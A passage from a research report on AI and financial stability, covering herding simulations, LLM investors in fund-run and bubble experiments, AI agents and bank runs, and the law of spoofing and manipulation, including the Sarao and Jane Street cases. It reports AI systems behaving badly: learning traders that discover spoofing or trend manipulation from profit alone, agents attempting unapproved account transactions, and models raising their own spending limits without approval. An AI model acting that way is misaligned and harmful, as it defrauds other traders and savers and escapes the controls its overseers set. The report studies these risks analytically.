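| 35% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 11.4% |
| 70% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 13.4% |
| 100% | 0.34 | 0.39 | 16.4% |

Doubling the AI share from 35% to 70% multiplies the extra fall by 2.5, so the claim holds in this example. But most of the acceleration comes from the expression 1 / (1 − r), which appears in the formula for every simple feedback loop. If price impact had stayed fixed at 0.5, the extra fall would still have been multiplied by 2.3.

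The remaining acceleration comes from the falling price impact, and this step is doubtful. In the model, price impact falls because market makers can partly predict the orders of investors who all think alike. Meng and Chen treat this fall as a loss of market depth. But they define price impact as the inverse of depth in their list of symbols, so a lower impact should mean a deeper market, in which each sale moves the price less. Consistent with that definition, the leveraged fund's loop gain in the previous section was proportional to price impact. If the formula here multiplied by price impact instead of dividing by it, doubling the AI share would raise r only 1.9-fold.

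The estimates are also less reliable than the algebra. Meng and Chen infer the 70% adoption share from the growing similarity of fund portfolios, not from a count of firms that let AI trade, and the share is far higher than any figure in the British survey. They acknowledge that their estimate of β cannot separate feedback from ordinary learning about a company.

Their best evidence comes from 99.5 million holdings that US investment managers reported between 2013 and 2024. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity of two large managers' portfolios rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 in the six years after, and reached 0.131 during the pandemic in 2020. The increase was larger among managers who seemed more ready to adopt technology, so AI may be one reason portfolios have become somewhat more alike. The reports are quarterly, so they can't show whether managers sold in the same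 minute.

Meng and Chen also argue that herding on AI could be hard to undo, because people who rely on AI lose the skill to judge for themselves. In their simulation, the move to AI took about eight years, and the move back took more than 15 years after the pressure to conform had ended. This result also depends on an assumed rate of skill loss.

### A run on a fund

The formula takes ρ as given. Researchers at the Bundesbank, Stanford University, the European Central Bank and the University of Naples Federico II tested how alike AI investors actually behave. In *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), they put two kinds of AI into a game about a run on a mutual fund, in which investors rush to take their money out.

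The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them must choose whether to redeem (cash in) now or stay. Anyone who redeems gets 1. To pay out that 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it sells in a hurry at poor prices. The investors who stay bear the cost. If W investors redeem, each of those who stay gets

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the economy. The best choice depends on θ:

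- Below 0.5, staying pays less than 1 even if everybody stays, so all should redeem.
- Above about 0.76, staying pays more than 1 even if all 29 others redeem, so all should stay.
- In between, it depends on the others. At 0.65, staying pays 1.30 if everybody stays and 0.85 if all the others leave. Redeeming is right if the rest redeem, and staying is right if the rest stay.

A run in the middle range leaves everyone worse off than if they had all stayed. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), Kazinnik explained that the researchers use "fragility" to mean such unnecessary redemptions.

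One group consisted of 30 Q-learning programs, which the researchers trained 25 separate times, for 500,000 rounds each time. The other consisted of 30 LLM investors, all running on DeepSeek's R1. Each LLM investor received the rules in writing and made its choice in a separate session. The researchers ran the LLM experiment three times, with the model set to give its least random answers. They tested both groups at 25 values of θ between 0.4 and 1.

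Both groups chose correctly where there was one right answer. In the middle range, all the Q-learners redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed invested when it was higher, in every training run. This cutoff is the best choice for an investor who expects each of the others to decide by coin toss. The programs could not communicate and had no instruction to follow one another.

The LLM investors made different decisions even though they were copies of one model with identical instructions. At a θ of 0.55, some stayed because they predicted that the others would pick the outcome that was best for everyone. Others redeemed because they predicted caution, guarded against the worst case or treated both choices as equally likely. Anand and colleagues attribute the different decisions to tiny numerical differences between sessions, which changed the model's line of reasoning.

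(The researchers inferred these expectations from the model's written reasoning, which may not be what produced the answer. Kohli cites work showing that the reasons LLM trading agents give are not reliably faithful.)

### The hot stove effect

Anand and colleagues then added the possibility of default. The investment now returned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average return was the same as before, so an investor who cares only about the average should behave the same way.

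The LLM investors did, because they calculated the average. The Q-learners redeemed far more often, even at values of θ where staying was better regardless of what the others did. They stopped redeeming only when θ was above about 0.85.

The reason is a bias that the management scholars Denrell and March named the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid. The cat never sits on any stove lid again, so it never learns that most are cold.

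In the experiment, each new result had a weight of 0.1 in a Q-learner's estimate. Suppose θ is 0.8, everybody stays, and a program has correctly learned that staying pays 1.6 on average. Each default multiplies this estimate by 0.9, so five defaults in a row reduce it to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. Five in a row happens about once in 3,000 tries, so it will probably happen during a long training run.

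From then on the program redeems, so it no longer gets the good results that would correct its estimate. It still occasionally stays at random, but the chance of this falls steadily, to under 1% by the end of training. Each program that switches to redeeming also lowers the payoff for those that stay, so more of them make the same mistake.

Further tests supported this explanation. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the excessive redemptions largely disappeared. Slower learning only postponed the redemptions. At a θ of 0.80, the programs first learned to stay and later drifted back towards redeeming, and they did so sooner if they put more weight on recent results.

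In another version, each investor received only a private, imprecise estimate of θ. Economic theory then predicts that investors will redeem if their estimate is below a cutoff of about 0.57. The LLM investors came close to this prediction, and all 30 now expected the others to use a cutoff. When the estimates were less accurate, the Q-learners again redeemed too much, but they no longer acted in unison because each had seen a different estimate.

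The LLM result may overstate how well the models would do in a real run. Random private estimates are characteristic of a famous textbook problem, which some of the models' reasoning mentioned by name. Investors in a real run don't get such a clear description. Wording affected the result even in the experiment, where fewer LLM investors redeemed when the description left out all references to funds and money. The experiment also used only one language model, and never mixed the two kinds of AI or included people.

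### AI investors compared with people

Herding by AI would make markets less stable only if AI herded more than the people it replaced, and several experiments suggest it herds less. In 2025, Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, put language models through classic laboratory tests of herding. The models relied more on private information and followed the crowd less than people do, although instructions to maximise profit could make them herd. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) lists other studies in which older LLMs produced fewer price bubbles than people, and newer reasoning models kept prices near an asset's true value.

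Saxena and colleagues suspected that these results were reassuring because the earlier markets contained too little variety. They repeated an experiment first done with people, using 15 language models from five developers. In each market, six participants forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods, and their forecasts set the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. The true value is 60, because a forecast of 60 produces a price of 60. But each extra unit in the average forecast adds 0.95 to the price, so when the average forecast is too high, the price ends up almost as high. Participants earn money only for accurate forecasts. If all six keep forecasting 100, the price is about 98 and each earns 93% of the maximum, even though the asset is worth only 60.

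Some models settled on the true value, while others produced bubbles like those in the human experiments. Saxena and colleagues define a bubble as a price above 300, five times the true value, for at least three periods in a row. When they mixed models in one market, the same set-up could lead to a calm market in one run and repeated bubbles in the next. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the models tended to produce them.

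The more advanced models did not reliably calm these markets. When placed among participants who followed the trend, models that would otherwise have forecast the true value began to follow the trend too. This is reasonable for a forecaster, since the others' forecasts determine the price. Saxena and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash raised its profits by anticipating the other participants, which also made the market more volatile.

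So the calmer behaviour of LLMs in earlier studies, even if real, may not carry over to a market with many different participants. All 15 models are also older than the leading ones of late 2026. Newer models may reason better about true values, but they may also agree with one another more. Kohli cites research finding that models' behaviour becomes more correlated as they become more capable.

### Shared models or shared rules

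Kohli, an independent researcher, asked which kind of similarity causes harm when AI agents manage the savings of millions of clients. The study simulates a market of 20 large US shares, using daily returns from 1990 to 2022. Each client's agent follows programmed rules to form a view, adjust the portfolio, run an automatic risk check and trade. Kohli set the correlation between the agents' views to match measurements of real language models, and the concentration of providers to match the chatbot market, in which one provider had 80.5% of worldwide use in September 2026.

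The study first calculates how much independent judgement such a group contains. If H is the sum of the providers' squared market shares, ρₓ is the share of a model's view that all models have in common, and h is the share that reflects the individual client, the group behaves like

1 / ((1 − h) × (ρₓ + (1 − ρₓ)H))

independent investors, however many clients it has. With H at 0.66, ρₓ at 0.48 and h at 0.4, the answer is about 2. Even with countless small providers it would be only 3.5, because the models would still have almost half their views in common.

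In the simulation, this hardly affected the market as a whole. Shared views mostly moved money from one share to another, which caused crowding in particular shares. Heavy selling across the market happened when risk checks made many agents cut all their holdings at once.

For this kind of selling Kohli derives a multiplier of the familiar form, 1 / (1 − κ), with a loop gain of

κ = πελα/D

Here π is the share of AI-managed wealth under an automatic risk rule, ε is how much those accounts sell for each unit of price decline, α is AI's share of the market, and λ/D is the price impact given the market's depth D. As with the leveraged fund, κ rises with price impact. If κ is 0.2 when AI manages 5% of the market, it reaches 1 at 25%, and each price drop then triggers enough selling to cause another at least as large.

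In the full simulation, the feedback loop weakened as selling grew, so it did not run away. This is because Kohli assumed, in line with studies of real markets, that price impact grows with the square root of the amount sold, so an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. Kohli measured the damage as the five-day price fall, caused by the agents' own trading, that only the worst 1% of periods exceeded. This fall was 0.62% when AI managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%, so a 15-fold rise in adoption increased it only about 3.5-fold.

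This is hard to reconcile with Meng and Chen's claim, although their study measures something different, namely how much AI enlarges an outside shock. Kohli also tested a harsher version in which price impact was proportional to the amount sold and every agent used a risk rule. The damage was much greater, at 3.08% with 5% adoption and 10.52% with 20%, but it still grew slightly more slowly than adoption. Whether risk grows faster than adoption depends on how price impact behaves under heavy selling, and neither study shows how it behaves in a market full of AI investors.

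Ordinary measures of risk would not have revealed the problem, since volatility was 19.5% a year without AI agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. In the 2008 crisis, they sold early and bought back before the bottom, which made the low point slightly shallower.

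Since the same simulated clients and prices appeared in every test, Kohli could compare remedies directly. The table gives the change in the worst five-day falls when AI managed 5% of the market:

| Remedy | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant one | about 0 |
| Advice tailored more closely to each client | +3% to +6% |
| Random noise in each agent's view | 0 to +12% |
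| Spreading each sale over five or ten days | −24% to −36% |
| Giving accounts different risk settings | −43% to −52% |
| Capping AI trading on days of heavy one-way orders | −27% to −59% |
| The last three together, at moderate strength | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients, and the cap applied on fewer than 1% of days. Random noise cost clients up to 2.3% a year because it made the agents trade constantly. Different settings worked best when volatility triggered the selling rule, and slower selling worked best when losses triggered it.

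Having more providers did limit the damage when false news reached only one of them. When Kohli fed false bad news to the dominant provider's model, the market fell by 1.05%. When the false news went to one of ten equal providers, the market fell by 0.19%. If it reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of how many there were.

These results depend on how Kohli built the agents, whose views only shift a portfolio around a fixed target. Real chatbots might advise everyone to leave the stock market, which would make shared views matter much more. The simulation also leaves out bargain hunters who buy when prices fall too far, and traders who spot the agents' selling and sell ahead of them. It is more useful for deciding which remedies to try first than for predicting the size of the next crash.

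### Bank runs in minutes

Barr's speech in Milan applied the same fear to bank deposits. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) explains the argument. Until now, a customer has had to order each transfer. An AI agent could notice a better interest rate elsewhere, or a sign that the bank was in trouble, and move the money immediately. If many customers used similar agents, a bank run could unfold within minutes, before the bank could raise cash or regulators could step in.

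Bank runs have already become faster. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* points to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, when mobile banking and social media sped up withdrawals. People still had to hear the news and decide whether to withdraw their money, and AI agents would remove that delay.

If AI agents withdraw deposits within minutes, a bank may not have time to raise cash. Suppose a bank has 15 in cash for every 100 of deposits, and customers with AI agents hold 20 of the 100. If they withdraw all 20 over a week, the bank can sell bonds or borrow from the central bank. If they withdraw it in ten minutes, the bank may run out of cash even though its assets are sound. The danger depends on the share of deposits that agents control, so a few large companies could matter more than a million small savers.

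The argument depends on three assumptions: customers let agents move large sums without asking first, payment systems carry out the transfers immediately, and the agents reach the same decision at about the same time. Barr said large banks had reported agents attempting transactions in customers' accounts, and that the banks could not verify whether the customers had agreed. According to Infobae, he did not name the banks or say how many incidents there were, and the reports do not show that agents have caused a bank run.

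Whether agents would decide alike probably depends on the trigger. Anand and colleagues designed a game they consider relevant to bank runs, and the LLM investors in it disagreed when they had to guess what others would do. Agents responding to rumours about a weak bank would have to make the same kind of guess. Comparing two banks' interest rates is much simpler, and most agents would get the same answer. A run without any panic is therefore quite conceivable, though a bank could slow it by raising its own rate.

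Deposit insurance weakens the argument for ordinary savers, because a customer whose whole balance is insured has little reason to flee a failing bank, and a well-designed agent would account for that. But insurance would not stop an agent from moving money to earn a slightly higher rate.

Barr proposed strict identity checks, technical limits on what an agent may do, and the customer's explicit consent to each action. The consent rule would bring back the delay of human decisions and much of the inconvenience that people use agents to avoid. The technical limits would have to be built into the bank's own systems. BTC-ECHO reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten AI models on digital wallets from the company Circle, and that nine could raise their own spending limits without a person's approval.

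## What counts as market manipulation

Market manipulation requires a false picture of supply, demand or price, or an artificial price. If thousands of AI advisers sold in the same minute, savers could lose a great deal of money, but this probably would not be manipulation if every order was genuine. The third premise of the fear is that AI could create a false picture or an artificial price without anybody planning it. Whether this premise holds depends partly on what the programs do and partly on whether the definition of manipulation includes a state of mind. American law mostly includes one, while the main European rule mostly does not.

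### Three ways to mislead a market

The oldest form of market manipulation is spreading false information. Someone buys cheap shares in a company, spreads a rumour that a rival is about to take it over, and sells to the people who believe it.

Traders can mislead others without words by placing orders they do not intend to fill, which is called spoofing. In the order book from the start of this report, the lowest asking price is $100.10, and buyers have placed orders for 1,000 shares in all. Suppose a trader who wants to buy 200 shares first offers to sell 5,000 at $100.30 and another 5,000 at $100.40. The other traders now see more than ten shares for sale for every share that anyone wants to buy. The buyer at $100.00 cancels, and the worried seller at $100.10 drops the price to $99.95. The trader buys the 200 shares, saving $30, and cancels the orders to sell 10,000. Milbank's *The Law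 Surrounding Spoofing in the Derivatives and Securities Markets* adds that a trader can profit by betting on a fall before placing the false orders.

The third form is the hardest to recognise, because the trades are real. Suppose a fund holds a contract that pays it $10,000 for every dollar a share closes above $100. Just before the close, the fund buys 1,000 shares at an average of $100.50, which pushes the price to $101. The next day the price is back at $100, and the fund sells the shares at an average of $99.50 because its selling lowers the price. The fund loses $1,000 on the shares but earns $10,000 on the contract.

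In general, let λ be the price impact per share, Q the number of shares the trader buys, and B the number of shares the contract covers. If buying and selling have the same impact, then

profit = λQB − λQ² = λQ(B − Q)

The trade is profitable whenever the contract covers more shares than the trader has to buy. Liquidity affects the size of the profit but not whether the trade is profitable, so a trader with a large enough contract always has some reason to push the price.

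### Price impact, arbitrage, herding and collusion

All of this works by moving prices, but a seller who lowers the price misleads nobody if they really want to sell. An article on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2019) points out that anyone who supplies liquidity has some influence over prices, and that disruption to a market is not in itself manipulation.

Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling its equivalent where it is expensive. If a futures contract on an index costs more than the shares in the index, an arbitrageur sells the contract and buys the shares, which brings the two prices together. A manipulator can place the same kinds of orders, but to move a price away from the level that other people's trading would have produced.

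Investors who herd intend to carry out their orders, so they don't create a false picture of the market, even if their combined trading does harm. Tacit collusion doesn't require a false picture either. If market makers all keep a wide gap between their buying and selling prices, without any agreement, customers pay too much but can trade at exactly the prices they see. One might still call such prices artificial, but that word is vague, which causes trouble throughout this area of law.

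### Intent in American law

The main US rule against manipulating shares is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. According to Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, regulators and private plaintiffs must prove a manipulative act and scienter (a guilty state of mind, here meaning intent).

It is less clear whether recklessness (ignoring an obvious and serious risk) can replace intent. As the lawyers Houck and Stuart read the cases, recklessness may be enough if the defendant deceived people, but courts have consistently required a specific intent to manipulate if the defendant only made genuine trades on the open market. *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (Yadav, 2016) cites a case in which a New York court held that bad intent must be the overriding reason for the trades. Whether the share purchases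 before the close in the example above were lawful would therefore depend on why the fund made them.

Futures fall under the Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces. The Act's general ban, in the U.S. Code section *Prohibition regarding manipulation and false information*, covers any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance". The CFTC considers reckless use of such a device enough to violate the ban. Houck and Stuart object that Congress never meant to give the CFTC wider powers than the SEC has.

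In 2010 Congress added a separate list of disruptive practices. The U.S. Code (2024) defines one of them, spoofing, as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The list has an unusual mixture of standards:

| Conduct on a futures exchange | State of mind required |
| --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Intent to cancel the order before it trades |
| Disrupting orderly trading in the closing period | Intent or recklessness |
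| Violating bids or offers, such as buying at a higher price than the cheapest seller asks | None |

WilmerHale's *CFTC Staff Finalizes Guidance on Anti-Disruptive Trading Practices* explains that the CFTC refused requests to interpret these provisions on disruptive trading as requiring a manipulative purpose. Prosecutors must show that a spoofer meant to cancel the order, but they do not have to show that the spoofer wanted to move the price. King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement* says that recklessness is not enough to prove spoofing.

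A spoofer places orders intending to cancel them. A market maker also cancels most orders, but is willing to trade on them when placing them. An exchange's records can look much the same in both cases. Yadav describes how the trading firm Citadel Securities sent Nasdaq 65,000 orders for one company's shares in under a minute and cancelled every one. Citadel said such bursts were errors, and regulators accepted this, though some commentators did not.

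Yadav argues more broadly that automation makes familiar kinds of manipulation easier to prove but newer kinds harder to punish. Investigators can read a programmer's intent in the code for a spoofing strategy. But a program may also flood an exchange with orders because this is the cheapest way to carry out a legitimate strategy, such as finding the best price. Other traders bear the cost, and Rule 10b-5 offers them little protection because no one set out to deceive them.

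### Effect in European and British law

Under Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, a person manipulates the market by making a trade, placing an order or doing anything else that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The same applies to conduct that secures, or is likely to secure, an abnormal or artificial price. The regulator does not have to prove intent. The trader has a defence if they can show that they had a legitimate reason for the conduct and that it follows a market practice the regulator accepts.

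Intent and knowledge still matter in some cases. Someone who spreads false information breaks the rule only if they knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. Criminal punishment also usually requires more than proof of an effect. EU countries must make manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional. Britain kept the regulation in its own law when it left the EU, and its separate criminal offences depend on the defendant's intent, knowledge or recklessness.

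Article 12 names algorithmic and high-frequency trading explicitly. Orders from an algorithm, including cancelled ones, count as manipulation if they have one of the forbidden effects and do any of the following:

- disrupt or delay the exchange's trading system;
- make it harder for others to identify genuine orders, for example by overloading the order book;
- create a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, in particular by starting or strengthening a trend.

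The last item comes close to describing a feedback loop. It could cover a program that places orders to make others follow, but it would not cover the leveraged fund that sells because its lender demands money, since the fund's orders accurately signal that it has to sell.

The rule applies to a "person", which can be a company but not a program. A firm can therefore break the law through its trading program, even if none of its employees knew what the program was doing. The firm may then find it hard to establish a legitimate reason. EU law on insider dealing already creates a similar difficulty, according to another article on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025). The law presumes that anyone who had inside information and traded in the relevant shares used that information, and a firm can hardly disprove this if it cannot reconstruct how its AI reached a decision.

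### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

Navinder Sarao, the London trader whom US authorities charged in 2015 over the flash crash, is the easiest case for any of these definitions. Yadav reports that he worked from his parents' suburban house with slower, off-the-shelf algorithms. Prosecutors alleged that his false sell orders made up around 29% of all sell orders for the E-mini future on the day of the crash.

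In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement. He admitted placing orders that he did not intend to fill, which met the American test of intent. His conduct would also have met the European test, because a large number of false sell orders gives a misleading signal about supply.

Spoofing is an offence whether or not the price moves, so Sarao's guilty plea doesn't show that he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that he did. The case also shows little about AI, because Sarao used software to carry out his own plan, and the software made that plan easier to prove.

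### Jane Street and the Indian bank index

The case of Jane Street, an American trading firm, is much harder because it involves real trades. On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the firm of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares, to profit on options. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. A call option on an index gains value when the index rises, and a put option when it falls. The closing level of the index on the day the options expire determines what they pay.

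SEBI (2025) calculated that on 17 January 2024, trading in Bank Nifty options was equivalent to 353 times the trading in the underlying shares. Anyone able to move the prices of those shares could therefore affect the far larger options market.

1. When trading opened at 9:15, Jane Street began buying the bank shares and futures on them, mostly at or above the latest price. In the first eight minutes it bought 5.7 billion rupees' worth in six large banks, and the index rose by about 600 points, or 1.3%. By late morning it had bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth (about $515 million) and was by far the biggest net buyer.
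2. The higher index made calls dearer and puts cheaper. During the same hours, Jane Street sold calls and bought puts, and so built up a bet on a fall equivalent to 321 billion rupees, 7.3 times its purchases of shares and futures.
3. From 11:49 until the close it sold practically all the shares and futures again, often below the latest price. It took a loss on them, while the falling index made its options more valuable.

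This is the profit formula with B at 7.3 times Q. If the options' value had changed linearly with the share price, the firm would have made 7.3 rupees on the options for each rupee it lost moving the shares. SEBI also accused the firm of "extended marking the close", which meant trading heavily near the end of expiry day to influence the final level.

According to Informist, the alleged manipulation covers at least 18 expiry days for the Bank Nifty and three for another index, the Nifty 50, between January 2023 and March 2025. Over that period, the group earned 443.6 billion rupees on index options and lost 76.9 billion on shares and futures, leaving a net profit of 366.7 billion rupees, according to The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026). SEBI considers only 48.4 billion rupees of that profit (about $570 million) unlawful, Fortune (2025) reported. SEBI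 barred Jane Street from trading until the firm placed that sum in escrow, which it did within two weeks.

Jane Street denies manipulation and calls its trades conventional index arbitrage. Its lawyers told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal in October 2026 that the bank shares had sometimes moved in the opposite direction to its trades, Tiwari reports in *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*. The firm also points to two reviews in late 2024, one by the National Stock Exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October* reports that neither review found proof that the firm had moved the index to profit on options.

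The size of the options position is the hardest fact for Jane Street to explain. In textbook arbitrage the two sides roughly cancel out, but here the options side was 7.3 times as large as the other. That doesn't prove manipulation, because a firm may bet that prices will fall and buy shares to hedge only part of that bet. Knowing whether Jane Street would have bought the same shares as aggressively without the options would help. SEBI's lawyers say the firm has yet to explain its strategy clearly, while the firm says it needs more documents to defend itself.

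No final decision is near. The July 2025 order was interim, and SEBI is still investigating. Tiwari (2026) reported in *Jane Street appeal* that on 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its ruling on the narrower question of whether SEBI must hand over order logs and other records.

### A program told only to make money

Now suppose that nobody has a plan. A firm trains a program by reinforcement learning and rewards it only for profit. The program discovers that it can buy more cheaply after placing large sell orders and cancelling them. It has no concept of a false order, and its owners see only that it makes money. The argument that this is manipulation without a manipulator goes like this:

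1. Manipulation consists of giving others a false picture of supply, demand or price, or of setting an artificial price.
2. A program that learns only from profit can do this.
3. It can do so without any person having instructed, foreseen or noticed it.
4. The program has no intent that would make it a manipulator itself.
5. So there can be manipulation without a manipulator.

Simulations support the second premise. Rauterberg reports that programs rewarded only for profit learned to move a benchmark, a published price on which other contracts depend, in a way that would probably be manipulation if a person did it on purpose. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, also argue that self-learning agents could discover both old and new kinds of market abuse. But they found that most real trading systems then still combined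 humans and machines, so they were describing a possibility rather than a known case.

The third premise may be true only for a while. A firm's compliance staff can count cancelled orders, and once they have seen the pattern, the firm is at least reckless if it lets the program continue. The published experiments also make it harder every year for a developer to say that nobody could have expected such behavior.

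Whether a program can have intent depends on the program. A Q-learner has a table of numbers that shows little more than which actions have earned high rewards. An LLM agent might write, before placing its orders, that a large number of sell orders will frighten other traders into lowering their prices. Many people would call that a plan to deceive, even if no human read it, which would make the fourth premise doubtful.

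Most of the disagreement, though, is about the first premise. One side holds that deception requires intent to deceive. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, and a sell order seems to work the same way. A spoofer's order and a market maker's order can have the same size, price and lifetime, so a law that ignores intent may punish market makers for changing their minds, and they will protect themselves by offering less liquidity. Traders also need to know in advance what the law forbids, and they know their own intentions better than their effects on a market.

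The opposing view focuses on harm. A person who sold at $99.95 instead of $100.10 because of orders that were never going to trade lost 15 cents a share, whether a person, a learning program or a software fault placed those orders. Fletcher (2018), in *Legitimate Yet Manipulative*, proposes that regulators judge open-market trades by whether they make the market less efficient and undermine its integrity. Azzutti (2022), in *AI-driven Market Manipulation and Limits of the EU law enforcement regime*, likewise calls for a "harm-centric" definition. It is hard to say which harms should count, because traders lose money to better-informed rivals every day, and a large honest sale can depress a price more than a small spoof.

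The idea of deception can still apply to harmful trading by a program that intends nothing. Biologists say that a hoverfly's yellow and black stripes deceive birds, although the fly has no intentions. The stripes persisted because birds mistook the flies for wasps. One could similarly ask whether a program's orders are profitable because other traders draw a false conclusion from them. An investigator can test this by replaying the program in a simulated market where nobody reacts to unfilled orders. A spoofing strategy stops being profitable there, but a market maker's strategy still earns the gap between the buying and selling prices.

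This test is imperfect, because a fund that sells a large holding in small slices also profits from what others fail to realise. Almost everyone considers that legitimate, since the fund hides its plans but doesn't fake supply or demand. The test also requires access to the program and a good simulation of how others would have reacted. But it gives the first premise a workable meaning, under which the conclusion holds for the simple learning program.

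Under the Market Abuse Regulation, the case is manipulation, and the manipulator is the firm that placed the orders. In the United States, the same conduct would usually violate neither Rule 10b-5 nor the ban on spoofing, because no person intended to deceive or to cancel the orders. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl warn that traditional concepts such as intent and causation may stop working when an algorithm is both autonomous and opaque. The problem with intent applies mainly to American law and to criminal law in Europe, but the problem with causation applies everywhere, since even a rule based on effects requires a link between a false signal and someone's orders.

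### Who the misled public would be

"Manipulating the public" is a stronger claim than "manipulating the market". It implies that people outside the trading firms formed a false belief and acted on it, and that somebody gained as a result.

Spoofing often fails to meet the first of these conditions. The traders Sarao misled were people and programs that watched the order book second by second, which few ordinary savers do. He misled them only about how many E-mini contracts others wanted to sell at that moment.

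In Rauterberg's simulated market, the other traders gained as a group because the program traded at a loss to move the benchmark. Outsiders whose contracts depended on the benchmark lost money. Trillions of dollars in real contracts depend on similar benchmarks, so such outsiders could include ordinary savers. They would lose money without having formed any belief about the order book, and the traders who could see what was happening would have no reason to report it.

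SEBI's allegations against Jane Street come closest to the full meaning. Many small investors in India trade index options but never the shares themselves, so they use the index to judge what an option is worth. In SEBI's account, they took the morning rise as a sign of real demand for bank shares and paid too much for calls or sold puts too cheaply, and Jane Street profited. According to The Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents*, 91% of individual traders in futures and options lost money in the 2025 financial year, more than one trillion rupees in total. The 48.4 billion rupees that SEBI calls unlawful, earned over more than two years, is less than 5% of those losses, so most of them must have had other causes, such as trading costs, bad luck and better-informed opponents.

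The owner of a learning program receives the gain but may not know its source. The gain still matters because it is why the program keeps the strategy. A crash in which every automated seller loses money provides no such reward, so it is more likely to be an accident than something a program has learned to cause.

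## Whether a trading program can learn to manipulate by itself

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described how manipulation could arise without anyone planning it. Trading models might learn that they earn more when markets are under stress, and then "take actions actively to increase the likelihood of such events". The committee reported no actual case. Its scenario involved models with more autonomy than the ones firms were using, and it noted that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be in widespread production.

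The warning is a hypothesis. It assumes that a program can learn, from profit alone, that its own orders can move prices in its favour. It also assumes that the profitable move is large enough to amount to market stress. Researchers have mostly tested the first assumption, by putting one learning trader into a simulated or simplified market and watching for small manipulations, such as pushing up a single price or misleading others about demand.

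How much such an experiment proves depends on what the researchers built in. If a program's list of actions includes "spoof" and the program spoofs, the experiment shows that spoofing is profitable in that market, but not that a program would come up with spoofing by itself.

### Experiments with one learning trader

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) gave its trader the most help. The market is a small grid in which each square stands for a portfolio of two futures contracts, and an obstacle marks a contract that is hard to buy. The trader tries to reach the square with the most contracts. It loses 1 point for moving to another square and gains 1 for reaching the target. It can buy and sell honestly or choose a manipulative version of either action, which shifts the obstacle out of the way.

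The researchers knew every rule of the grid, so they could calculate the best action in each square without trial and error. Spoofing was among the best actions in most squares, and from one square it shortened the route to the target from four trades to two. When they raised the penalty for manipulative actions to as much as 4.53 points, to represent fines, spoofing disappeared from the best strategy. It remained when they made it fail half the time, or even nine times in ten. These results are useful evidence about deterrence, but spoofing was already one of the actions available in the grid.

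Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, tested a trading program that was given no hint about manipulation. The study used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful candidates from a large population, mixes them and adds random changes. Each candidate was a timetable of 800 decisions to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing, and was scored only on profit. The 900 other traders in the simulated market based their orders on the share's true value, its recent trend and chance.

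In the best timetable found after 1,500 generations of 10,000 candidates, or 15 million simulated markets, the program bought heavily at the start. The price rose, and other traders began to follow the trend. This feedback loop kept the price rising after the program had almost stopped buying. The program then sold to those traders at the higher price.

Prices in this market were easy to move, because the traders' highest possible weight on the trend was 100 times their highest possible weight on true value. Mizuta also ran the search only once, and the other traders drew the same random numbers in all 15 million markets. The winning timetable was therefore fitted to one simulated day, and nobody could use it on another.

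For comparison, the same algorithm searched again, but this time its orders had no effect on prices. The best timetable now simply bought while the price was below the true value. Firms usually test strategies under the same condition, by running them on past prices, which cannot react (backtesting). A program cannot learn that its orders move prices if they never do so in training, so the risk depends heavily on how a firm trains its programs.

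The learner in *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) could respond to events. It was a Q-learner in a simulated market with 1,010 other traders. Ten of these were fast traders that predicted price moves from the order book, so they could be fooled. The learner's reward was its gain or loss in dollars whenever it closed a position, minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. It could buy at once, offer to buy slightly below the market price, renew or cancel that offer, sell, or do nothing.

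Each of these actions is innocent, but the list was not quite neutral, because Byrd had checked beforehand that a hand-written spoofing rule could make money with it. Byrd also trained a detector on the orders of a deliberate spoofer. It gives each run of 20 consecutive messages a score between 0 (honest) and 1 (spoofing).

| Trader | Detector score | Its average daily profit | Fast traders' average daily result |
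| --- | --- | --- | --- |
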